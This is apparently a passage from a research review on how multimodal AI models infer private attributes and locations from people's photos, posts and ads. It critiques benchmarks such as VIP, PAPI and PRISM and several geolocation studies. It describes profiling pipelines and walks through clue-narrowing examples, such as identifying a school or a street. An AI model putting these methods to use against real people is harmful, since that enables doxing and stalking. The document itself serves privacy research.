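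Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on the kind of information, who receives it and on what terms. If Mr. S's doctor works out that he has a raised risk of cancer, the inference fits the norms of a medical consultation. An insurer that reaches the same conclusion from his holiday photos may break a norm, even though the reasoning and the probability are identical. An inference can therefore be unacceptable even if it adds nothing to public knowledge, and acceptable even if it reveals a great deal. The theory's weakness is that the norms may be unsettled, as they are for strangers who run AI models over other people's photos.

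In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which goes beyond the rights that existing law clearly gives people. Organisations would have to justify high-risk inferences about people in advance by showing that the data are an acceptable basis, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is reliable. People could then challenge the results. The coeliac guess might fail on reliability, since it is wrong 77% of the time, and even a very accurate guess could fail on relevance.

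These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different people's decisions. Differential privacy helps a researcher decide how to publish a study, and helps Mr. S see how little he risks by joining it. Nissenbaum, Wachter and Mittelstadt address what the insurer may do afterwards. The smoking studies are also defended on the ground that their conclusion didn't depend on Mr. S's own data. That defence doesn't apply to photographs, because if he deletes the only photo that shows his cigarettes, an insurer who relied on it can no longer conclude that he smokes. He may have posted the photo willingly, but that is a separate argument, based on consent.

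In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that listed what a language model could infer from a person's ChatGPT history, and 18 regular users rated 215 of these inferences about themselves. The participants were few, knew AI well and had typed the material into a chatbot themselves, so their answers may not apply to people whose photos a stranger has analysed.

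Most participants were more curious than upset, and comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One woman was startled that the system had inferred that she might be socially isolated. Participants judged 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to have. Another participant felt that an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity was a violation, given the political climate. Of the inferences that made participants uncomfortable, they considered 22 inaccurate and 15 accurate.

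Participants' comfort varied most with who would use the inferences. They rated each inference for three possible recipients. Comfort averaged 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside apps used it to act on the person's behalf. The inference's content and accuracy were the same in all three cases.

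## What models infer from everyday photos and captions

Treating a post as a row of microdata assumes, among other things, that visible details predict hidden ones better than population figures do. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed that this holds for some online data, well before multimodal models existed. They studied about 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes. Given the Likes of one gay man and one straight man, their statistical model correctly distinguished them 88% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, it was right 85% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on weaker clues.

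That model had to learn from thousands of people whose answers the researchers already knew. Language models don't need those examples, because they have already learned from their general training which phrases go with which ages, jobs and cities. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 real Reddit users' comments and asked it for personal details such as age, income and place of residence. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, close to what people achieved with far more time and money.

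Three benchmarks test what models can infer from photos. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced VIP, *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAPI, and *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* introduced PRISM. Their scores are hard to compare because the researchers obtained the photos and true answers in very different ways.

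| | VIP | PAPI | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the photos | Reddit users posted them, and the researchers picked forums likely to have suitable ones | Volunteers picked ten that hinted at the answers | AI models generated them from the answers |
| Source of the true answers | The researchers' own inferences, checked against the poster's comments | The volunteers | The profile from which the posts were generated |
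| Scoring | Right or wrong, with some leeway | Mostly partial credit | 0 to 100, from two AI judges |
| Best average for a single model | 77.6% | 79.7 | 49.2 |

PRISM's models worked in three steps instead of answering a single prompt, and the 49.2 is the mean of Gemini's twelve published scores.

### Reddit photos with almost nobody in them

Tömekçe and colleagues wanted to know what a model could infer from a room or an object, so they mostly avoided photos of people. They labelled each photo themselves, using only the image and, where necessary, a web search, and recorded only the attributes they could reliably infer. Then they read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, including 128 for sex, 82 each for age and income, and 31 for occupation.

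GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, did best of the seven models tested. It got 94.5% of the labels right for sex, 77.4% for occupation, 74.4% for age and 46.3% for income. Models got full credit for naming the right country even when the label named a city or state. Without this lenient marking, GPT-4V's average would have been about 66% instead of 77.6%.

Only 54 labels belonged to photos that showed any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection, so GPT-4V could rarely rely on a person's appearance. It was right on 88.9% of those labels and 76.4% of the rest. This is good evidence that a model can infer attribute values from incidental details, which the kitchen example depends on.

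The result is less certain because of how the researchers obtained the true answers. If a researcher saw a floral bedspread, concluded that a woman lived there, and found nothing in the comments to contradict this, "female" would have been recorded as the true answer. A model that relied on the same stereotype would then be marked correct even if a man lived there. Checking the comments would have caught some of these errors, but only for people who had mentioned the relevant fact.

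Models could also lose points by being cautious. Gemini Pro scored only 52.3% on inferring sex, mostly because it often replied that it couldn't tell without a person in the picture, and those replies counted as wrong. GPT-4V refused many direct questions on privacy grounds, but it answered when Tömekçe and colleagues changed the prompt.

The researchers spent about 40 hours labelling the photos by hand, worth $1,400 at their university's rates, while GPT-4V processed the whole dataset in five minutes for $12. But they spent part of those 40 hours finding out which questions could be answered from each photo, and then asked the model only those questions. An intruder with a new photo wouldn't have such a list.

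Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, gives a formula that shows why this matters:

score = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses.

The leakage rate is the share of questions that the material can answer. Reading accuracy is the share of those answerable questions that the model gets right. Lucky guesses are the share of all questions that the material can't answer but the model still gets right. In VIP the leakage rate is close to 1 by design, so the 77.6% mostly measures reading accuracy.

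Suppose an intruder asks a model ten questions about an ordinary photo, and the photo contains the answers to only two. With VIP's reading accuracy, the model would get about 1.6 of those two right on average. If it guessed the other eight and was right 30% of the time, it would get another 2.4. Its score would be about 40%, and more than half of its correct answers would be guesses not based on the photo.

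Al Ameen tested the formula mainly on sixteen invented companies, using six systems, four of them language models. None of the six ever answered 56 of the 128 questions correctly. Always choosing the most common answer would have produced most of every system's score. In a smaller test on sixteen invented people, guessing could account for an even larger share of the scores.

### Ten photos from each volunteer

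PAPI's answers are more reliable because they came from the volunteers themselves. Liu and colleagues recruited 251 people from 31 occupations. Each supplied ten photos and answered questions on twelve attributes, including age, income, health, leadership and Myers-Briggs personality type. With a single detailed prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.7 on average and GPT-4o scored 75.9.

The photos were not a random sample, though. Volunteers were told to choose photos that "subtly rather than explicitly" reflected their attributes. The researchers then checked that the photos fitted the answers and discussed any mismatch with the volunteer. Some volunteers submitted similar public images instead of their own. So a nurse who never photographs anything related to work would still have had to find a picture that hinted at nursing, possibly one of somebody else's hospital.

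An ordinary album contains much weaker evidence. In the albums that Yan and colleagues invented for their benchmark, only about 13% of photos contained key evidence for the facts a system had to find. They also inspected 120 facts in the real albums of ten volunteers, and the typical fact took four photos to establish.

This affects how to read PAPI's test of photo numbers, which Liu and colleagues describe as using 50 of the volunteers.

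| Photos per person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2 | 51.2 |
| 7 | 72.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| 11 | 80.1 | 76.2 |

More photos clearly helped. But each volunteer had picked the ten photos together to cover the twelve attributes, so removing five took away hints they had deliberately included. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing information. Five more photos from a normal account would probably help less, since many would repeat the same dog or the same view. The ten-photo scores for the sample of 50 are also identical, to the decimal, to those for all 251 volunteers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the researchers may have copied them from the main results.

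The scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of correct answers. Guesses about sex were marked right or wrong, but guesses about seven other attributes, including income level, earned more credit the closer they were to the answer. For four others, including personality type and occupation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the highest-scoring of the models tested, graded the similarity between guess and answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

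Partial credit can make guessing look like inference. A Myers-Briggs type has four letters, each with two options, so random guesses would score 50 on average if the grader gave a quarter of a mark per letter. The four main models scored between 54 and 59 with a single prompt. On a five-step scale where an answer loses a quarter of a mark for each step of error, always choosing the middle step would score 70 if all five steps were equally common. The same four models scored between 73 and 79 on income level. The actual marking rules may have differed, but without a baseline score for guessing, nobody can tell how much the photos contributed.

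Liu and colleagues raised the scores with a procedure called HolmesEye. A vision model first describes each photo separately, then compares the photos in groups of three. A language model combines the notes into a draft profile and lists what is missing. The vision model searches all the photos again for the missing information, and the language model makes the final decisions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HolmesEye scored 90.5, compared with 75.5 for people who looked at the same kind of photo sets and could use search engines. HolmesEye took about three and a half minutes to profile each person, and the human judges took about eleven and a half.

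The gain of nearly eleven points over the single prompt is more informative than the score of 90.5, because both conditions used the same photos and marking. The paper also reports a score of 86.4 for HolmesEye with Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta released that model as text-only, so it is unclear how it could have handled the photos.

### PRISM's invented users

PRISM uses more than 500 invented users, after a first attempt with real data. In that attempt, models were shown pairs of images and texts from Reddit and gave inconsistent answers. A model might offer five attributes for one image and thirteen quite different ones for the next, and without a fixed list of attributes, the answers couldn't be scored. PRISM also describes informed consent as close to impossible to get for a study that tests how far a privacy violation can go.

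Each user begins as a profile with twelve attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, income, relationship status, location, appearance, shopping habits, hobbies, health and religion. A language model draws these from distributions based on real statistics. More of the profiles are set in Asia because more internet users live there. Income depends on occupation, and hobbies depend on age.

Suppose the profile describes a 29-year-old male chef who cycles. The next model invents events in his life, such as a Sunday ride after a late shift. Another expands his hobbies and these events into a list of topics, and a third writes a post about the ride in his voice. The image generator worked badly when given such material directly, so another model first turns the post into a detailed description of a picture, which the image generator then draws. Each finished user has two or three sets of images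 and posts, and more than three topics with several articles on each.

The test works backward from the images and text to the profile. One model extracts clues from the text, and another examines each image along with its text. A third uses both sets of clues and all the original material to fill in the twelve attributes. Two judges, GPT-4o and a version of Qwen, score each answer from 0 to 100 against the profile. In a second condition, the models receive only the text.

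The table gives the mean score of the six models tested, which were Qwen, GPT-4o, Gemini, Doubao, Grok and GLM.

| Attribute | Text only | Text and images | Best model with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.5 | 92.9 | 99.8 |
| Age | 7.2 | 44.0 | 66.0 |
| Appearance | 4.4 | 28.5 | 33.9 |
| Occupation | 59.2 | 72.2 | 78.4 |
| Health | 35.0 | 42.9 | 50.7 |
| Education | 6.6 | 13.6 | 38.3 |
| Religion | 49.1 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
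| Relationship status | 22.4 | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| Shopping habits | 31.0 | 32.0 | 50.8 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Location | 49.8 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 | 65.6 |

Over all twelve attributes, images raised the average from 29.5 to 42.8. About 85% of that gain came from sex, age and appearance, which anyone can see when a photo shows the user. For the other nine attributes, the average rose only from 36.0 to 38.7. PRISM therefore shows that models can describe a person in a picture, but gives much weaker evidence that they can infer hidden facts from the surroundings. The kitchen photo has no person in it, so only the weaker result applies.

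In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, adding images lowered all six models' scores for inferring hobbies. The paper suggests that pictures add little when the text already states a hobby, and may introduce ambiguity. If a post says that a chef cycles and the generated picture also shows a guitar, a model may add music to the list of hobbies and score lower. A photo can thus make the inferred profile less accurate, which can't happen when an intruder joins two tables and gains a correct column.

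### Photos made from the answers

In PRISM, the profiles containing the correct answers came before the photos, and a system wrote the posts from those profiles. Posts written this way are likely to reflect the profile, which makes their clues more reliable than those in real posts, where a chef might share a picture of a sunset.

In the earlier example, a person whose photos showed gluten-free flour had a 23% chance of having coeliac disease. Suppose a generator put the flour in 95% of the kitchens of people with the disease and only 0.1% of other kitchens. The same calculation would then give a chance of about 90%. A model tested on the generated kitchens would seem to detect the disease reliably, but in real kitchens most of the people it flagged because of the flour would not have it.

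The team also used some of the tested models to create the data and judge the answers. It created the data with Qwen and Doubao, along with DeepSeek, and used Qwen and GPT-4o as judges. A model may more easily recognise a clue written by a related model, and a judge may give higher scores to answers phrased in its own style. Gemini had neither advantage and still had the highest average, so these overlaps can't explain all the results.

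PRISM gives no imputation baseline, so its scores don't show how much a model could have guessed without the posts. The problem is clearest in the scores for inferring sex from text alone, which average 18.5, with Doubao at 4.2. Random guessing would score about 50 if the profiles were split evenly between the sexes. The models probably often left the answer blank, and the judges gave blanks no marks. Adding images raised the average score by 74 points, but the improvement over random guessing was at most about 43 points.

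A model's score can depend heavily on how willing it is to guess, which researchers partly control through the prompt. In *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of profiling from text, one prompt tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference and not to guess from stereotypes. The instruction is sensible, but a test that marks "Unknown" as wrong would penalise a model for following it.

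The income results are even stranger. No model scored above 5.4, although the profiles tied income to occupation and the models scored 72 on occupation. Human participants scored zero in the comparison described below. Someone who knows that a user is a surgeon should do better than that, even with a broad guess. Perhaps the profiles gave exact amounts, or almost everyone left the item blank. On VIP, GPT-4V was right about income 46% of the time, and on PAPI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79. The range from 5 to 79 probably reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models.

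### The comparison with people

Twenty computer science graduate students, who could use search engines and language models, also tried to fill in the profiles for a random subset of PRISM's users. The paper reports that every tested model did better than the students, with Gemini ahead by nearly 18 points. That gap is based on the students' average score of 36.28 in the paper's text, but the results table gives their average as 37.11.

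The published averages for the models don't match their own twelve scores.

| | Published average | Mean of the twelve scores | Recalculated lead over the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37.1 | 37.1 | – |
| Gemini | 54.3 | 49.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen | 50.0 | 41.6 | 4.5 |
| Doubao | 49.5 | 41.1 | 4.0 |
| GLM | 47.5 | 39.1 | 2.0 |

The published figures for Qwen, Doubao and GLM are each 8.33 points too high, as they would be if someone had added an extra 100 to the total before dividing by twelve. Gemini's is 5.03 points too high, with no such obvious explanation. After correction, every model still scores higher than the students, but three of the four leads fall below five points.

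The lead is so small that the number of profiles the students saw matters. Their scores for education, occupation and relationship status are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 answers for each attribute. With 20 answers, one more correct guess raises the score by five points.

Gemini's lead came mainly from hobbies (57 against the students' 17), age (61 against 22), shopping habits (50 against 13) and occupation (92 against 55). The students did better on education (35 against Gemini's 17). A person can have several hobbies and shopping habits. A model will readily list many, but a student with many profiles to finish may name one hobby and move on, which would make the students look less perceptive than they were.

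The difference in speed is more convincing. The students took 486 minutes in total, while Gemini took 196 and GLM took 57. An intruder who wanted to profile thousands of accounts would care more about speed than about a two-point lead.

### Real accounts with names

Real accounts usually come with a username and often a first name, so a photo can add much less information than it seems to in PRISM. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, measured this on 263 American accounts on X. They gave GPT-5 the names first, then added the short biography, one post, two more posts and finally the profile picture.

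| Information given | Age group right | Gender right | Race right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| + biography | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| + one post | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| + two more posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| + profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

The picture added one point for gender, because the names had already revealed it, whereas images added 74 points in PRISM. The picture helped more with age and race, but a single post had improved the age guesses slightly more than the picture did.

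These figures probably overstate how much names and pictures reveal. Yang and colleagues chose users who had posted about their birthdays and whose gender and race seemed clear, and excluded ambiguous cases. Their annotators relied on first names and selfies to label gender, and mainly on selfies to label race. The model then received much of the same evidence. The last step also switched the model from GPT-5 to GPT-4o, so the picture may not account for all of the gain.

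### What 891 people's Facebook ads revealed

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), another study on real people, used a much harder test. It examined 435,314 Facebook ads shown to 891 Australians between 2021 and 2023. The participants had installed a browser plug-in that recorded the ads and had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Nobody had selected the ads for their clues or removed participants whose ads revealed nothing.

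Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each ad's image and text into a short description. It used these descriptions to infer a profile for each browsing session, with supporting reasons. It then combined the reasons from all of a person's sessions into a final profile.

The researchers compared the results with a baseline that always gave the most common answer in Australia, according to census and election data. The model beat it easily on most attributes. But the volunteers were not typical Australians. For example, 64% of those who gave their gender as male or female were men, so the baseline, which guessed "female" for everyone, was right 36% of the time. The paper's breakdown of the participants allows a stricter baseline, which always gives the most common answer in this group.

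| Attribute | Model | National baseline | Most common answer in the group | Gain over the group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 36% | 64% | +11 |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41% | 21% | 21% | +20 |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% | +5 |
| Education | 45% | 22% | 42% | +3 |
| Party preference | 40% | 3% | 37% | +3 |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 9% | 16% | −7 |

The apparent success on party preference mostly disappears against a stronger baseline. The national baseline was right for 3% of people, the share who preferred the Liberal–National Coalition. Always answering "Labor" would have been right for 37%.

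An outsider wouldn't know the make-up of the group, so the stricter baseline resembles the ideal imputation that Kabir and colleagues thought too demanding. It also understates how much the ads revealed about gender. The model did well on both men and women, and in an evenly split population it would probably have beaten a coin toss by 25 percentage points or more. Its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average, which could be close enough for an advertiser or a fraudster. For education and party, though, the model learned very little from the ads that it couldn't have learned from the group's make-up.

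These results don't apply directly to photos, because people don't choose their ads, and the ads partly reflect what Facebook has already inferred about them. A kitchen photo may also contain a more specific clue than most ads do, such as a hospital lanyard. Still, the study tests the fourth claim more fairly than PAPI or PRISM does, because it used real people, their own answers and whatever clues happened to appear.

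### Newer models and newer tests

GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the models in PAPI and PRISM were on the market in 2025. All are much less capable than the models available in late 2026. Tömekçe and colleagues found that models ranked in nearly the same order on VIP as on a general test of visual reasoning, so newer models should be better at reading photos too.

A more capable model still can't recover facts that the material doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues tested several models on 100 browsing sessions. Newer models did much better on gender, with GPT-5 right 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for human judges. GPT-5 scored 46% on education and 25% on party preference, compared with 47% and 32% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Small differences are unreliable with only 100 sessions, but neither score shows the large improvement seen for gender. A few ads may contain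 little information about how someone votes.

The most relevant test of later models is *What Your Posts Reveal*, from June 2026, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 50 invented users have 500 posts and 1,569 images in total. As in PRISM, an AI model wrote the profiles first. It then planned which attributes each user would reveal and spread the evidence across the text and images of the posts. Inferring about 63% of the revealed attributes required connecting several posts.

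| Method | Share of revealed attributes inferred |
|---|---|
| Text only | 34% |
| Text and images, one post at a time | 49% |
| A method based on HolmesEye | 54% |
| One AI agent with search, maps and text recognition | 63% |
| Argus, the researchers' own system | 71% |

Argus keeps a list of hypotheses about the user. If a photo shows part of a housing estate's name, it records a possible home. When another post provides a second clue, it can search for the place and compare the pictures. It adds the home to the profile only if the evidence passes a check. Without that check, Argus gave vaguer answers but inferred more attributes (74%), because a guess counted if it was right at any level of detail.

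Images added 15 percentage points here, compared with about three for PRISM's nine less visible attributes. The researchers had deliberately put some facts only in the pictures, so the gain partly reflects how they designed the test. They also counted only the 781 of 1,393 profile attributes that they had chosen to reveal. If Argus got none of the others right, it recovered about 40% of all the attributes in the profiles.

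The method based on HolmesEye scored 54% here, while the original scored 90.5 on PAPI. The two tests mark answers differently, but the clues here were also harder to use because the facts about these users were scattered in fragments, while PAPI's volunteers had chosen ten photos to represent themselves.

Inference is still harder than reading for recent models. *PriMobiBench* (2026) tests what models can learn from screenshots of people's phones. Models reliably recovered facts stated on the screen but did much worse on facts they had to infer, where strong and weak models also differed more.

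## Location inferred from a photograph

A phone usually stores coordinates in the photos it takes. Researchers can remove the coordinates, ask a model where the photo was taken and measure the error in kilometres. With hobbies or personality, someone has to judge how close the answer is. Location is also an unusually useful quasi-identifier. Sweeney's attack on the hospital file relied on a ZIP code, and a model that infers location from a photo gives an intruder the same kind of information.

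### How clues narrow the search

Suppose the calendar in the kitchen photo comes from a school called St Anne's, and the country has 40 schools with that name. Only four of them are in the region where the supermarket chain on the bag operates. If the calendar shows a half-term holiday in an unusual week, and only one of the four schools' councils sets its holiday that week, the intruder has found the school and the town. The intruder needs all three clues, since the bag alone fits millions of people. The method is fragile because if a visiting relative brought the bag from another region, the intruder discards the right school at the first step.

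*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called GeoTrace, in which a model first lists the clues in a photo without guessing the place. It then narrows the location from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, and searches the web for places that fit. In one example, the photo showed shop signs for Sephora, Blue Nile and, faintly, Pinstripes. One chain's sign could be from any town where it has a branch, but the model found all three together in Domain Northside, a shopping district in Austin, Texas. With GeoTrace, GPT-5-mini placed 17% of photos within 1 km of where they were taken, compared with 8% when the researchers simply asked it for the location and 11% when they also let it search the web.

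Some clues indicate a region and others a street. When Gemini 3 Flash came within 1 km, signs appeared in its reasoning in 69% of cases, small street fixtures in 66%, architecture in 56% and road features in 55%. For photos it located only roughly, the most common clues were the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). However, Shi and colleagues left out the photos the model got wrong. Signs may have been just as common in those, so the figures don't prove that a sign makes a precise answer more likely.

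*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 street panoramas from large cities and compared its average error for different clues. Errors were smallest when the model used stations, bus stops or airports, followed by text. The model mentioned building style for 97% of the panoramas. Vehicles were a poor clue, partly because Google blurs number plates in Street View. Plates are often legible in ordinary photos, and *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found them among the clues that models used most, along with street signs and rubbish bins.

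A model's guesses tend to be either very close or far off. In the panorama test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error was 1.1 km and its mean error was 141 km. Zhang and Cheng explain this with the example of a Spanish colonial-style building, which might lead a model to guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid but never a spot 200 km outside Mexico City. A few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate the mean, so the share of photos located within a fixed distance is usually more informative.

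### How close models get

Earlier systems needed special training. PIGEON, which Stanford researchers published in 2024, was trained on locations from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a Street View scene is. Just over 40% of its guesses were within 25 km of the correct location. General-purpose models now reach similar or better figures without that training, although they were tested on different photos.

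In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The best, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of images resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location. Even with a much looser threshold of 100 km, it correctly placed only 11.6% of street views from around the world.

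Two tests from autumn 2026 used newer models. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used 6,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026), by Postma and Ramalho for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, used 52 photos that had never been online, so no model could have seen them in training.

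| Test | Photos | Best model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | Resembling social media posts | GPT-4.1 | 61% | – |
| Grainge and colleagues | 3,000 from Flickr | GPT-4.1 | 19% | – |
| Zhang and Cheng | 300 big-city panoramas | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 82% |
| Anthropic | 6,000 from Flickr | Claude Mythos Preview | 24% | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 outdoor photos without landmarks | Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 58% |
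| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished | Several | At least 19% | Over 50% |

The 61% is a poor guide to ordinary posts because about 85% of the images in that set contain text, whereas the typical volunteer in Yan and colleagues' album study had readable text in 17% of their photos. The sample may also have been small. All 25 models scored whole percentages on this set, which suggests that Grainge and colleagues used about 100 of its 1,000 images. If so, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 71%. A better estimate for ordinary outdoor photos is that about one in four can be located to within 1 km.

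The two street-view results differ so much because the studies used different scenes. Zhang and Cheng used panoramas from within 10 km of the centres of large cities, where signs are plentiful, and gave the model views in four directions. Grainge and colleagues included rural areas in many countries.

Anthropic concluded that its best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating photos. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, compared with 151 km for the top GeoGuessr players in the PIGEON study. But the players were given Street View scenes, while the models were given Flickr photos, which often show landmarks. Shi and colleagues had to filter landmarks out of a smaller set from the same Flickr collection.

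*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by giving 23 models 42 locations from the finals of the GeoGuessr World Cup. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged the equivalent of 70 km, in one minute and with a map to click on. When the researchers stopped Opus 4.8 from moving along the street, its score improved to the equivalent of about 110 km. They didn't test the Mythos models, which may do better, but the result gives reason to doubt that models in general had overtaken the best players.

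On questions that asked for the name of a place, the five strongest models named the right country 82% to 89% of the time, but the right street only 27% to 45%. Only 11 questions asked for a street, and each of these models got three to five of them right.

### What extra views and searches add

In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash named the right city in 50% of cases when it could move through a street scene, compared with 40% when it had four fixed views. But most of the models Mao and colleagues tested did better without movement, mainly because moving used up their limited number of steps. Several photos of the same street on one account could give an intruder extra views, though the intruder still couldn't move through the scene.

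*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that can crop an image to isolate distinctive details and submit the image to search engines such as Google and Yandex to find similar pictures. The agent improved accuracy by about 11% at country level and 5% at finer levels, and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Some of the improvement came from answering more often, because the researchers counted "unknown" as wrong. The agent also scores how easy an image is to locate, adding 30 points for a landmark and up to 20 for text, and subtracting 10 for an indoor scene. This scoring suggests why the kitchen photo would be hard to locate.

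A search engine doesn't always help models locate a photo. In Mao and colleagues' tests, it improved the scores of 7 of 13 models on the World Cup locations and only 4 of 13 on another set. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its World Cup score, largely because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on every World Cup location after using its steps on searches. Search is probably most useful when the photo contains something specific to look up, such as three shop names.

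Models differ widely in how often they give an address when asked. GPT-4o gave one for 13% of Luo and colleagues' photos, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one for 85%. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang et al., 2026) found that 14 leading models often revealed more in sensitive contexts than people considered appropriate.

### From a city to a street

Researchers often call an error of up to 25 km "city level" and an error of up to 1 km "street level". A circle with a 25 km radius covers 1,963 square kilometres, 625 times the 3.1 square kilometres covered by a circle with a 1 km radius. The number of residents usually differs by a smaller factor, because the wider circle includes fields and woods.

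Suppose someone posts a photo of their front garden, and their captions reveal that they are a nurse, have a child at primary school and have just stopped working nights. Assume, for illustration, that 1% of adults are nurses, 20% of nurses have a child at primary school, and 2% of those nurses have just stopped working nights.

| Location known to within | Adults living there | Nurses with a child at primary school | Also just off nights |
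|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 600,000 | 1,200 | 24 |
| 1 km | 6,000 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 564 m | 1,900 | 4 | 0.08 |

With a city-level location, about two dozen people fit everything the poster has revealed. With a street-level location, the expected number is 0.24, and the formula used for the kitchen photo gives about a 79% chance that nobody else fits. Captions that are fairly safe when only the city is known therefore probably single out one person when the street is known. This assumes that the photo shows the poster's own garden and that nurses are spread evenly across the area, although many may live near a hospital.

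A precise location also makes it easier to find a name. Voter lists and property records are organised by address, so an intruder who knows the street can look up residents' names or visit the street. A 25 km circle contains too many streets for that. Even a 1 km circle is less precise than the term "street level" suggests, since it contains 6,000 adults in this example. To find the house, an intruder would need something like a visible house number or a matching picture of the front door.

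Luo and colleagues used the 564 m threshold in the table because it equals the 1,850 feet that California's privacy law uses to define a precise location. They took 500 photos in six parts of California. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 20% of them within that distance, compared with 6% for people with little experience who could search the internet. With three guesses per photo, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reached 22%.

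Luo and colleagues also measured how much the models narrowed down the area to search, in bits. Each bit halves the area. Their formula is

bits = H + r × log₂(A / (π × d₁ × d₂)),

where r is the share of photos for which the model gave a usable answer, A is the Earth's land area, and d₁ and d₂ are the median and mean errors. H is a small extra term, at most one bit, that depends only on r. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, r was 0.845 and the errors were 4.6 km and 14.8 km, which gives 0.6 + 0.845 × 19.4, or about 17 bits. (The published score is 1,702 because the researchers multiplied by 100.)

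Seventeen bits correspond to an area about 130,000 times smaller than the Earth's land surface. An intruder would usually gain less than this from a photo, because the person's account often already reveals roughly where they live. Knowing only that a photo comes from California is worth about 8.5 bits. The measure is also based on land area instead of population, and people mostly take photos where many others live. The number of people who still match is therefore a better measure of re-identification risk.

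### Where the photo comes from and where the poster lives

In most of these tests, the correct answer was where someone took the photo, so the scores don't directly measure how often an intruder could find the poster's home. For example, a model can locate a beach photo to within ten metres without revealing anything about where the poster lives.

| Study | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
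| Grainge, Shi, Mao and their colleagues; Zhang and Cheng; Postma and Ramalho | Coordinates of the photo or scene | Place of the photo |
| Luo and colleagues | Coordinates of the photo, sometimes at a home | Place of the photo |
| Anthropic, Flickr photos | Coordinates of the photo | Place of the photo |
| Anthropic, tweets | Centre of the area where the user tweeted most | Residence, from text |
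| Tömekçe and colleagues | Separate labels for each | Both |

In VIP, Tömekçe and colleagues separated where a photo was taken from where the person lives. VPI-COCO, a dataset described in *Who Can See Through You?* (2025), combines the two by defining location as a person's current or habitual place of "living or activity". A model could therefore get the same credit for correctly identifying a holiday resort as for identifying a home.

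The share of photos a model can locate can be much larger than the share that lead an intruder to the person's neighbourhood. Suppose that 30% of someone's outdoor photos (an invented figure) were taken within 1 km of their home, and that a model locates 26% of their photos to within 1 km. If the model is equally accurate near home and elsewhere, only about 8% of the photos lead the intruder to the neighbourhood where the person lives. An intruder with the whole account could look for places that recur, which would make it easier to tell a home from a holiday destination.

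Photos of homes may also be harder to locate. Luo and colleagues found that the share of photos models located within 564 m was 11 percentage points lower for homes with nobody in the picture than for people in public places. The share was almost three points lower still for photos that showed both a home and a person. The researchers worked in public or semi-public places and took some of the pictures from a car, so the results give little evidence about photos taken inside homes, such as in kitchens.

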